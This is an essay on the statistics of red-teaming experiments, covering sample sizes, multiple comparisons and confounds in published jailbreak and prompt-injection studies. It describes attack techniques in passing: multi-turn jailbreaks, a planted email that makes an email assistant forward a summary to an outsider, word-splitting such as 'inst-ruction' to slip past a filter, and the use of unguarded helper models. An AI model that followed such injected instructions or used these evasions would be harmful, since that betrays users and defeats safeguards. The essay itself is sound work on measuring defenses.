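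The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5 percent level by the number of comparisons. Holm's method, which Feffer and colleagues used in their study of red-teaming instructions, gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/k, where k is the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. If four comparisons give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200, Holm's thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so 0.004 and 0.015 count as significant. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0125 for all four comparisons, so only 0.004 would count.

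Correcting for multiple comparisons requires larger samples. With ten comparisons, each tested at a level of 0.05/10, each arm needs 134 sessions instead of 79 to detect a fall from 40 to 20 percent. If the researchers decide beforehand to compare each defense only with the undefended model, there are four comparisons and each arm needs 112 sessions.

### When nobody succeeds

The usual error bars also fail when successes are rare. Miller recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that these error bars are usually much too small with fewer than a few hundred data points. With no successes in 20 sessions, for example, the standard error is √(0 × 1/20) = 0, which would imply certainty that no attack can ever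 work.

A better approach is to find the highest success rate that could plausibly produce no successes. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if 79 sessions produce no successful attack, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is about 3/79, or 3.8 percent. Bringing the bound below 1 percent takes 299 sessions without a successful attack. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same number for automated tests.

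The rule of three also assumes that sessions are independent. If 30 people attack ten times each and all fail, dividing 3 by 300 gives an upper bound of 1 percent on the success rate per session. It is safer to divide by the 30 people, which means that up to about 10 percent of similar attackers might succeed at least once in ten sessions. The data can't show which bound is closer to the truth, because the ICC can't be estimated when every attack fails.

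The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign also depends on the attackers. Kaur compares the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model with the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. If these chances are 90 and 10 percent, one failed campaign is nine times as likely with the safe model. If they are 90 and 85 percent, five failures in a row are only about 7.6 times as likely with the safe model. Attackers who can break nearly every model, or almost none, provide little evidence about which model is safer.

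### Why strong defenses are hardest to compare

A developer choosing between two good filters may want to know whether one lets through half as many attacks as the other. The table applies the formula for success rates to this question.

| Success rates compared | Sessions per arm | Expected successes, both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 79 | 47 |
| 10% and 5% | 432 | 65 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,316 | 69 |
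| 1% and 0.5% | 4,671 | 70 |

When success rates are low, the study needs about 70 successes regardless of the exact rate, so comparing better defenses takes more attempts. Zhang and colleagues paid about $20,000 for 144 hours of expert work, or $139 an hour. At that price, the study in the last row would cost about $13 million if each session lasted ten hours.

Giving each attacker more time reduces the number of attackers a study needs but may not reduce the total hours of work. Suppose experts need 500 hours on average to break one filter and 1,000 to break the other, and their chance of success per hour stays constant. With a ten-hour limit, about 2 and 1 percent succeed, and the comparison needs 2,367 people per arm. With a 100-hour limit, 18 and 9.5 percent succeed, and it needs 249 per arm. The shorter study takes about 47,000 hours of work in total and the longer one about 46,000.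 A longer limit saves hours only if people get better at attacking a filter as they study it, which is plausible for experts.

Another option is to give red-teamers an easier goal, such as extracting one forbidden answer instead of ten, or getting a request past the filter whether or not the model then gives a useful reply. Alotaibi and Ahmed made a similar choice when they used a weakly protected model as their main target, because several defenses almost never failed on a better-protected one. But the easier goal may measure something else. Kaur cites a rule from medicine that a substitute outcome supports claims about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the relevant population. For example, a filter that stops most single answers may still fail completely once someone finds a general method.

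Researchers can also keep the difficult goal and score partial progress toward it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which tested an earlier version of Anthropic's jailbreak filters, counted how many of ten forbidden questions each red-teamer got answered. An answer met the looser threshold if it had half the detail that a model without safety training would give, and the stricter one if it had similar detail. Nobody got more than six answers at the stricter threshold, so a count of people who got all ten would have been zero.

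In an invented comparison, suppose attackers average three answers against one filter and two against another, with a standard deviation of two. The number of people needed per arm is

2 × 7.85 × 2² / (3 − 2)² = 62.8, or 63

The same study would have almost no chance of succeeding if it counted only scores of ten out of ten. However, partial scores give attackers something new to exploit. In Anthropic's test, red-teamers mainly exploited how the grading worked instead of getting around the filters.

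A trial can have too little statistical power if its planners expect too many successes. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without help from language models. The researchers had expected 40.4 percent to finish the core tasks with AI and 18.8 percent without it, but only 4 of 77 finished with AI and 5 of 76 without it. At such low rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

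Hong and colleagues then divided the work into 22 steps and compared the share of each group that reached each step. The share was larger in the AI group for 21 of them. Using a statistical model of how far people got, they estimated the probability that AI helped at between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task. The count of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people appear at every step and anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. The step-by-step analysis was also exploratory. A red-teaming study that expects few full successes could define its steps before the first attack and make progress through them the main outcome.

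## What comparisons without random assignment can show

Most tests in which human red-teamers attack defenses don't use random assignment, but they still make comparisons, for example between people and automated attacks, or between the same attacks with and without a defense. *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that many conclusions about which system is safer come from comparing attack success rates that measure different things. Four well-known studies show what such comparisons can establish and where they fail.

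### People against defenses that had stopped automated attacks

In 2024, Li and colleagues at Scale AI, a data-labeling company, tested four defenses. Each was a modified version of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model now long outdated. RR and CYGNET disrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. LAT trains the model while disturbing its internal processing, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through an answer.

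Most of these defenses had done very well in tests against automated attacks that used a single message. Real users hold conversations, so the researchers had experienced red-teamers chat with each model for as many turns as they liked. The red-teamers tried to get the models to comply with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection. One red-teamer had 30 minutes for each request. If the attack worked only partly, a second person started again from scratch. If a reviewer rejected a claimed success, a third person tried. The researchers then used GPT-4o as a final filter, which removed 6 to 12 percent of the jailbreaks that human reviewers had approved.

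| Defense | Requests broken by any of six automated attacks | Requests broken by people |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% (its developers' own tests) | 70.4% |

According to the paper's summary, people succeeded more than 70 percent of the time against defenses that held automated attacks to single-digit success rates, but this isn't true of RR. Still, the results show that a defense can stop automated attacks without stopping people.

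These comparisons don't show why human attackers did better than automated ones, because only the humans could send several messages. About 92 percent of the successful conversations took more than one turn, but nobody tested how people would have done with a single message.

The researchers also tested RMU, a method meant to make a model forget dangerous biology, using 43 questions. The red-teamers had no technical training in biosecurity and found 30 minutes too short, so they chose their own questions and worked without a time limit until the group had spent 240 hours. They got answers to about 11 more questions than the six automated attacks combined. Successful submissions took 20.5 minutes on average, but that figure understates the difficulty, because even 43 successes at that pace would account for only about 15 of the 240 hours.

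### The missing undefended model

Li and colleagues did not have people attack the original Llama model, so their study can't show how much any of the defenses helped. For biology, they compared the model's scores on multiple-choice questions before and after RMU, but nobody attacked the model without RMU.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) includes a long review of the Scale AI paper that points out the missing undefended model. ChatGPT 5.1 wrote the review as part of a small study of how people and AI could share the work of peer review. ICLR had rejected the Scale AI paper after four human reviewers scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. None of them mentioned this gap, although one complained that the study had no human attacks limited to a single message.

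Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to check its own review, and it found no faults. This check was not independent, and the review mixes a CYGNET result into its discussion of the biology test. But the review is right about the undefended model, because none of the human attacks that Li and colleagues describe targeted it.

The closest thing to a comparison is a survey of the red-teamers. One wrote that LAT felt "marginally more difficult to break" than normal Llama 3 and that the same tactics worked on both. Another found LAT definitely harder than most models they had worked with, but was not comparing it with Llama in particular. Both answers are impressions from memory.

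### Why the human results don't rank the defenses

RR held up best against the human red-teamers and DERTA held up worst on the same 240 requests, but RR may look strong partly because people attacked it with the least experience. The survey suggests that they worked on RR first, then DERTA, CYGNET and LAT. One red-teamer joined only at the very end of the work on RR. Another discovered a trick on LAT that they had not thought of when they attacked CYGNET. A third said that the organizers had apparently banned a tactic that worked well on DERTA.

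The rule for second attempts adds another problem. Suppose each attacker fully succeeds on half the requests against either of two defenses. Against defense A, another 30 percent of attempts bring a partial answer, while defense B never gives partial answers. Because a partial answer brings in a second attacker, the success rate against A rises to

0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 65 percent

The rate against B stays at 50 percent. B looks stronger only because its failed attacks don't lead to another try.

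### Replaying attacks with the defense switched off

The human test of *CommandSans* does include an undefended system. The target was an email assistant that could read, search and send messages. An attacker planted one email in its inbox, and the user then asked for a summary of emails about the bank UBS. The attacker tried to make the assistant forward that summary to an outsider or send a particular message to someone else. Attackers had the source code but not the trained filter, and after each attempt they could see which parts of their email the defense had removed.

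The attack success rates of 34.37 percent without the defense, 2.82 percent with it and 1.69 percent with an improved version fit 122, 10 and 6 successes out of 355. The paper does not explain where the first rate comes from, but its other results fit the same total. The assistant completed the user's request in 98.03, 99.72 and 99.44 percent of cases, or 348, 354 and 353 out of 355. The paper also reports that the user could not have detected 31.15, 20 and 50 percent of the successful attacks, or 38 of 122, 2 of 10 and 3 of 6.

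The researchers trained the improved version after the test, so its results must come from replaying old attacks. The undefended results very likely do too, because the totals match.

If so, the comparison is informative about those 355 emails. At least 112 of the 122 attacks that worked without the defense failed with it. Random variation in the assistant's behavior could explain only a small part of this difference.

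The comparison is less informative about how well attackers would do against each system, because they write different attacks for different targets. One attacker got past the filter by breaking up words, as in "inst-ruction" and "se-nd". Nobody would do this to an assistant without a filter, and the broken words may make the message less persuasive.

| Attacks | Work on undefended assistant | Work on defended assistant | Apparent effect |
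|---|---|---|---|
| 100 plain emails, written with the defense off | 60% | 1% | −59 points |
| 100 disguised emails, written with the defense on | 30% | 10% | −20 points |
| All 200 emails, replayed on both | 45% | 5.5% | −39.5 points |

People who attack the undefended assistant succeed with 60 percent of their emails, and people who attack the defended one succeed with 10 percent, so the defense lowers success by 50 percentage points. Replaying only the disguised emails understates this effect because they work poorly against an undefended assistant. Replaying only the plain emails overstates it because the people who wrote them never had to deal with the filter. If researchers replay both kinds, the estimate depends on the proportion of each.

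*CommandSans* does not report how many of the attackers' emails were written with the defense on. Most probably were, because the challenge was to get past the defense. If so, 34 percent underestimates how often people would succeed if they were attacking an undefended assistant, and the defense probably lowers human attackers' success rate by more than the reported 32 or so percentage points.

The replay is weak evidence on whether the improved version is better. According to the paper, only one submission beat the original defense without breaking up words, and retraining stopped all the successful attacks that did break them up, so one of the original ten successes would still work. Six attacks beat the improved version, so about five must be attacks that the original had blocked. Retraining would have fixed nine failures and introduced five, and chance could easily produce a split like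 that between two equally good filters (p = 0.42).

The success rate per email is also different from the chance that the defense stops a given attacker. Attackers beat the original defense about once in every 36 submissions, and an attacker who can see the filter's output can make that many attempts. The paper does not report how many people took part or how many of them succeeded.

### A contest in which people chose their targets

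Nasr and colleagues ran their contest on ten models and five defenses. Contestants attacked AI agents with prompt injections. For each defense, the researchers paired one user task with one attacker's goal and set up two challenges, one with the defense and one without. They gave the models false names and did not tell contestants that a challenge might include a defense.

This gives every defense an undefended baseline, but contestants chose which challenges to enter and how often to submit, and very few tried them all.

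Most of the defenses look harmful in these results. The table shows how many models had a higher or lower share of successful submissions with each defense than without it.

| Defense | How it works | Higher with defense | Lower with defense | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Protect AI | Filter | 4 | 0 | 2 |
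| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The attack success rate was higher with the defense in 17 of 30 comparisons. For example, the Protect AI filter appeared to raise the rate from 12.8 to 32.5 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning.

As with PromptGuard, the likely reason is that people who had broken a model could gain by sending shorter versions of the same attack. The shortest successful prompt in each challenge won $200. Each success also scored 5,000 points minus the number of tokens in the prompt, and the top seven contestants shared another $14,600.

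Suppose ten people each need 20 submissions to break an undefended model and then move on, so 10 of their 200 submissions succeed, or 5 percent. Ten others each need 40 submissions to break the defended model, but then send 40 shortened versions of the attack that worked, half of which also succeed. In total, 210 of their 800 submissions succeed, or 26 percent. The attackers' success rate is about five times as high against the defended model, even though they needed twice as many submissions to break it the first time.

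Contestants could also copy a prompt from one challenge to the other because both used the same task and goal. Anyone who broke the undefended model first would start the defended challenge with a prompt that already worked. If the defense was weak, many of the first submissions there would succeed.

Comparing the number of successes instead of success rates doesn't help. Contestants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 69 on MELON, but these counts depend on how many people tried and how long they continued after succeeding. A more useful analysis would count the submissions each person needed for a first success, using only the first challenge that person entered from each pair. It still wouldn't correct for differences in who chose to enter which challenge.

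The contest provides much better evidence that the defenses can fail, since people broke all 29 combinations that the researchers also attacked with an automated search. The search failed on nearly a third of them with up to 800 queries per combination, while the most efficient contestant needed as few as 50. The paper cautions that people put different amounts of effort into different combinations, and that asking everyone to make the same number of attempts would have made the comparison more reliable.

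### What the automated search adds

Nasr and colleagues also ran their automated search on undefended models. The same program attacked every version with the same query limit, so these results compare the defenses more fairly than the contest does. The table shows some of the results and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when not under attack.

| Defense | Attacks that worked, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attacks that worked, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, GPT-5 Mini |
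|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 74% | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 75% | 47% | 76% |
| MELON | 89% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 71% | 39% | 49% | 54% |

PIGuard lowered the attack success rate by 29 percentage points on Gemini and 26 on GPT-5 Mini. These reductions are substantial, but about half or more of the attacks still worked, which is too many to call either system secure. PIGuard also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed.

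The paper concludes that defenses based on prompts, such as Spotlighting, offer no more protection than no defense. That fits the Gemini results but not those for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate by 28 percentage points. Some of this difference may be due to chance, because the search ran only once on each task and its results vary a good deal between runs. Repeating the search would be worthwhile before anyone dismisses Spotlighting.

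These figures measure each defense's effect on one program. They can't be combined with the contest results to estimate the defenses' effects on people, because people broke combinations that the program could not.

### Filters that nearly everyone failed to break

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on examples generated from a "constitution," a written list of what a model may and may not discuss. In the human test in *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over about two months. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one.

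This test had no comparison group. Nobody spent 3,000 hours trying to jailbreak the same model without its filters, so the test doesn't show how many universal jailbreaks the filters prevented.

Anthropic did make such a comparison in a separate automated test, sending a fixed list of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without filters. The success rate was 86 percent without filters and 4.4 percent with them.

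The two tests also used different filters. The version that people attacked refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a less restrictive one for the automated test. The two results together do not show that the filters stopped people from finding universal jailbreaks 95 percent of the time, because only the automated test had an undefended arm, and it involved no human attackers.

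In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a newer version in a test with eight questions. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

One success is too few to tell whether the newer filters were weaker. If the rate of universal jailbreaks per hour were the same in both tests, a single success would have a 55 percent chance (3,700/6,700) of occurring in the second. The tests also differed in their questions, participants and rules.

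*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports more than 1,700 hours of attacks on later filters. No attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a success rule out a rate above about one per 1,000 hours, while 1,700 hours rule out only a rate above about one per 570 hours. The later filters may well be stronger, but the shorter campaign gives weaker evidence of that.

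### What a single success can prove

A single successful attack refutes the claim that no attack can beat a defense, so refuting it doesn't require a comparison group. The attack counts even if the attacker was unusually skilled, had practiced on other models or chose the easiest target.

An attack must have actually succeeded, and the claim must cover it. CYGNET's own website ended a conversation when the system detected harmful content, but Li and colleagues used a programming interface that let people continue. Their attacks succeeded on 17 more requests this way, which would have raised their success rate from 70.4 to 77.5 percent. They excluded these successes because a visitor to the website could not have continued the conversation. Nasr and colleagues found that the contest's automatic scoring sometimes failed, so human judges reviewed submissions when contestants appealed.

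Developers rarely claim that a defense is unbeatable. One success doesn't refute a claim that fewer than 1 percent of attackers will succeed. To test that claim, researchers need to know how many people tried and who they were. Failure to find an attack proves even less. Nasr and colleagues write that a test can, at most, fail to prove that a defense is broken.

Measuring how much a defense helps is a different task, because the answer also depends on how the same attackers would have done against the undefended model. Their success rate there can't exceed 1. If r is their success rate against the defended model, and the defense doesn't help them, its effect lies between

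r − 1 and 0

For DERTA, r was 87.9 percent, so DERTA lowered people's success rate by at most 12.1 points, even if they could have broken the undefended model on every request. For RR, the limit is 48.3 points. These limits apply only to success under that test's rules. A defense could still make attacks much slower without preventing many of them from succeeding within 30 minutes.

The invented filter that only 2 percent of attackers beat could have lowered the success rate by at most 98 points. An uncontrolled campaign can therefore show that a defense does little, but not that it does a lot. A developer with a limited budget could start with a small campaign against the defended model alone. If most attackers succeed, there is little reason to pay for a comparison group. If almost none do, the developer still has to find out how often similar people would succeed without the defense.

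## Which attackers the results apply to

A trial with random assignment measures a defense's average effect on the people who took part. Random assignment doesn't establish whether the defense would affect other people similarly, which is a question of external validity. If a developer tests a filter only on students, for example, the results may not apply to other attackers.

### When a defense stops novices but not experts

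In this invented example, a filter blocks most of the tricks that anyone can find online, but experts write their own.

| Attackers | Succeed, undefended | Succeed, defended | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50% | 5% | −45 points |
| Experts | 90% | 80% | −10 points |

If w is the share of experts in the trial, the expected average effect in percentage points is

−45 × (1 − w) − 10 × w

The filter's average effect is −41.5 points when 10 percent of the red-teamers are experts and −13.5 points when 90 percent are. Two teams could therefore run sound trials of the same filter and get estimates that differ by a factor of about three because one recruited at a university and the other at a security company.

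If researchers report results for novices and experts separately, a developer can use its own estimate of w. For example, if 2 percent of the people who try to misuse the model are experts, the effect is −44.3 points. This calculation assumes that novices and experts outside the trial respond to the filter like those in it, and that everyone attacks alone.

The second assumption often fails. Suppose five experts independently attack the defended model, and anyone who succeeds posts the method online. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97 percent. Novices can then copy the method, and far more than 5 percent of them may succeed. When people share attacks, the experts' results matter a lot even if few attackers are experts.

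A trial can also miss the best attackers because they are rare. Four teams won prizes in Anthropic's 2025 public test, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. If each team counts as one of the 339 participants, a random sample of 50 participants would have missed all four teams about 53 percent of the time.

### Designing for differences in skill

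Researchers can stratify by skill, dividing attackers into skill groups and randomly assigning the people in each group to the experiment's arms. If four of 20 attackers are experts, stratifying puts two in each of two arms, whereas assigning all 20 without stratifying could put all four in the same arm.

Researchers have to measure attackers' skill before assigning them to defenses, for example from earlier contests or an hour spent attacking a third model. They can't use performance during the trial, because experts facing a strong defense can score as low as novices.

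Researchers usually have to recruit the best available attackers deliberately. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced an invite-only program for experienced red-teamers and people who had shown they could find jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes work with government red-teamers, who used the filters' scores to refine their attacks. A trial should analyze such attackers as a separate group, because adding three of them to a hundred novices would barely change the average.

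Reporting effects by group requires more participants. By the formula for success rates, detecting a fall in experts' success rate from 90 to 80 percent takes 197 experts per arm. With ten per arm, the 95 percent interval around a measured effect of −10 percentage points would run from about −41 to +21, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the filter has no effect on experts or stops many of them.

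If the effect in such a study is statistically significant for novices but not for experts, that doesn't show that the filter works only on novices. To show that, the researchers would have to test the difference between the two effects, which in this example takes about 36 people in each of the four combinations of skill and arm. They should also record attack times, since a filter may slow experts down even if most of them eventually succeed.

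### How much the instructions matter

Results also depend on what researchers ask attackers to do. Feffer and colleagues studied this by surveying earlier work and running simulations, and the two methods support different conclusions.

The survey covers 38 human exercises and 190 automated methods. The instructions to attackers varied in 13 ways, including whether they gave examples, whether they defined harm, and how long they were, which ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Instructions for people usually began with an objective and often listed forbidden actions. Those for AI attackers usually assigned a role, such as an expert red-teamer, and often told the model that ethical limits did not apply.

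The survey shows that two tests of the same system for the same harm can have very different instructions. It can't show how much the instructions matter, because the surveyed exercises also differed in their attackers, models and judges.

In the simulations, an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, acted as the attacker and followed the 45 versions of the instructions. It was also one of the five targets. A separate model judged the replies. The researchers analyzed 20,812 attacks after excluding failed responses.

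| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate | Did the researchers assign it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names a broad harm, a narrower one or a specific one | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% | Yes |
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% | No |
| Without or with examples | 14.4%, 21.7% | No |
| Without or with definitions of harm | 18.7%, 15.1% | No |

The largest difference was between instructions with and without examples, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the examples, so the difference could reflect other ways the five source texts differ. More attacks wouldn't resolve this, because there would still be only five texts.

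In the experimental part, the effect of instructions depended on the model. Attacks on GLM-5.2, the most heavily guarded target, succeeded 13.9 percent of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general and 5.3 percent of the time when they named the production of the poison ricin. Across all five models, the same change lowered the rate only from 14.6 to 12.5 percent. Feffer and colleagues think naming a severe harm triggers refusals from well-guarded models.

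The instructions given to attackers could change a defense's measured effect even when both arms receive the same ones. If a defense mainly detects explicit requests, it will look stronger against attackers told to pursue one well-known harm than against attackers told to find anything dangerous. Randomly assigning attackers within each arm to one of two sets of instructions would show how much the defense's effect depends on them.

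Giving the arms different instructions is worse. If examples caused the difference in the table and had the same effect on people, giving examples only to the undefended arm would make a useless defense appear to prevent a third of successful attacks. Feffer and colleagues call for studies with human participants because simulations can't replace them.

### Paying people for new attacks

In *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems*, a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Walter (2026) reports two preregistered online experiments in which human red-teamers tried to get a language model to produce harassment. Walter randomized whether participants had a financial incentive to find something new, and measured how harassing and how novel the model's output was, along with a score that combined the two.

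Developers might pay red-teamers for novelty because finding the same flaw repeatedly adds little. Walter studied whether this incentive makes people explore more widely or only dilutes their effort, and found that it backfired.

For example, suppose the researchers multiply a harm score by a novelty score. A familiar tactic that scores 8 for harm and 0.3 for novelty gets 2.4. An unfamiliar tactic that the attacker carries out badly scores 2 for harm and 0.9 for novelty, so it gets 1.8. An attacker who pursues novelty would then find less harmful output and also get a lower combined score.

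Walter's experiments show why pay has to be the same in every arm, although they did not compare defenses. Developers may want to offer a larger prize for breaking the defended model because that model seems harder to break. In the earlier example about boredom, attackers on average needed 20 minutes and lost patience after 30, and 60 percent succeeded. If a larger prize doubles their patience on a model with a useless defense, 75 percent succeed, and the defense appears to help attackers.

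### AI attackers as subjects

Researchers can reset an AI attacker to the same starting state before every session, so it carries nothing over from the last model and can attack the defended and undefended models in any order. It also doesn't get bored, and researchers can run it thousands of times.

A thousand runs of one AI attacker give a precise estimate of a defense's effect on that attacker but little evidence about others. To generalize, researchers need several attackers built on different models, and even those may share weaknesses that people don't have. The automated search in the 2025 prompt injection contest, for example, failed on nearly a third of the combinations that people broke.

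AI attackers can also refuse to attack. Feffer and colleagues turned off their attacker model's reasoning because the model refused when reasoning was on. An attacker's refusal can look like a successful defense, so researchers should count these refusals separately.

### Anthropic's automated attacker

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. A bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they report. Anthropic's *Previous goals* explains that the company might need to stop attackers more sophisticated than a bounty could simulate.

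In October, Anthropic announced that it had met the goal. It had tested an automated system on eight questions and three generations of its filters against biological weapons, and compared the system's findings with the best human submissions from bounties that ran between April 20 and September 11. The system's findings were better on 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter, and tied on the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

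The system is called Anvil, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's later technical post. Anvil runs several independent copies of Claude in parallel. In one of the bounties on the biological filters, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a highly severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others.

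These results are strong evidence that Anvil can find more serious flaws in these filters than bounty participants did. They are weaker evidence about relative skill, because the two sides had different resources. The 24 to 48 hours are elapsed time, and several copies of Anvil working in parallel can do much more in two days than one person. Comparing only the best results also favors the side that makes more attempts.

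智东西 also reports that Anvil's jailbreaks were more severe on average for the same number of requests, so extra requests don't explain its whole advantage. But Claude can do a lot of reasoning before each request, and the request count doesn't include that work. Anvil also has tools for probing the filters' scores. If people in the bounties could not see those scores, some of the difference comes from better information.

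This matters little for finding flaws before criminals do, but it does matter if researchers want to use Anvil instead of people in a trial. People also used a wider range of attacks than Anvil. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of both sides' attacks into 54 strategies, of which both sides used 30, only people used 18 and only Anvil used six. A filter that stopped every strategy in Anvil's sample could look perfect in an automated trial and still fail against the 18 strategies that only people used.

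The strategies that only people used were less effective (median score 0.38) than those that only Anvil used (0.65). Anvil also had a higher average score on 21 of the 30 strategies that both used. Using both kinds of attacker would therefore test a defense more thoroughly than using either alone.

### Comparing safeguards with an AI attacker

Anthropic also used Anvil to compare a model with its safeguards on and off on hacking tasks in a simulated environment. According to 智东西, most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on. The safeguards raised the cost by up to 28 times.

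The safeguards might stop many people, even though Anvil still completed the great majority of tasks with them on. Its success rate alone could therefore understate their effect. At one message a minute, sending 1,000 messages takes about 17 hours and sending 10,000 takes about 167. Anvil can keep going that long, but a person might well give up far sooner.

It is also uncertain whether improvements against Anvil carry over to real attackers. Anthropic has some evidence about this from its work on filters that keep users from extracting a model's hidden reasoning. The table shows how many requests Anvil needed before half its sessions succeeded.

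| Model | Earlier filter | Current filter |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |

As the filters improved, the success rate of extraction attempts in real traffic fell from 33.8 percent to zero on Fable 5.1 and from 18.6 to 8.1 percent on Opus 5, an older model. Anthropic cautions that other protections changed during the same period. The people making the attempts may also have changed.

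A better check would run the same randomized comparison on several defenses with both human and AI attackers. If the defenses that most reduce AI attackers' success also most reduce human attackers' success, developers could use AI attackers to screen new defenses and reserve human trials for the most promising ones.

### Human attackers with AI help

Expert attackers already use software heavily. In another test on hidden reasoning, human experts needed more than 27 hours and about 102,200 requests to find their first substantial leak. That is up to 3,800 an hour, far more than anyone could type. Anvil needed 435 requests. The worst leaks found by the experts and by Anvil were about equally severe.

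AI help could change a defense's effect as well as the overall success rate. If AI help lets the novices in the invented example attack like experts, the filter's effect on them shrinks from −45 to −10 points. But it can also leave the comparison between defenses almost unchanged. Redwood's adversarial training, for example, roughly doubled attack times with or without the attack tool.

Trials meant to predict what happens after release should therefore give human attackers the AI help that real attackers are likely to have. Attackers in both arms need the same tools, in the same versions, and the same training in using them. With enough people, researchers can also randomize who gets this help and measure how much it changes the defense's effect.

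The helper should be a model that doesn't refuse the work if real attackers can get one. Safeguards blocked up to 97 percent of red-teaming sessions when Anthropic left them on for the model that Anvil used to attack. But less restricted models are available. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) used a downloadable version of the open model Gemma 4 12B that someone had modified to remove its refusals.

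AI help also makes success harder to define. Outside experts tested 22 combinations of hacking task and guarded model for Anthropic and reported breaking 11. In nine of these, they used a less guarded or unguarded model to write or run attack code. Anthropic's strict rule required the guarded model to carry out every step, so at most two of the 22 combinations count as broken under that rule. Anvil broke all 24 combinations in the full set.

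The strict rule is useful for testing whether one model's safeguards work. But a criminal doesn't care which model wrote the code. To measure how much a defense reduces real harm, researchers should count successes that used a helper and add an arm in which attackers have only the helper. The numbers below are invented.

| What attackers can use | Share who succeed |
|---|---|
| Helper only | 30% |
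| Helper and defended model | 35% |
| Helper and undefended model | 70% |

In the first arm, 30 percent of attackers succeed without the stronger model. Access to that model raises the success rate to 70 percent when it is undefended and 35 percent when it is defended, so the defense reduces the increase from 40 points to 5, or by seven-eighths. Without the first arm, the defense would seem to prevent only half of all successes.

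Results from attackers who use AI help can go out of date quickly. Anthropic found that Anvil generally broke more targets when it ran on a stronger Claude model, and human attackers with AI help may improve in the same way. Researchers should record exactly which AI helper their attackers used, and rerun both arms when much better ones become available.
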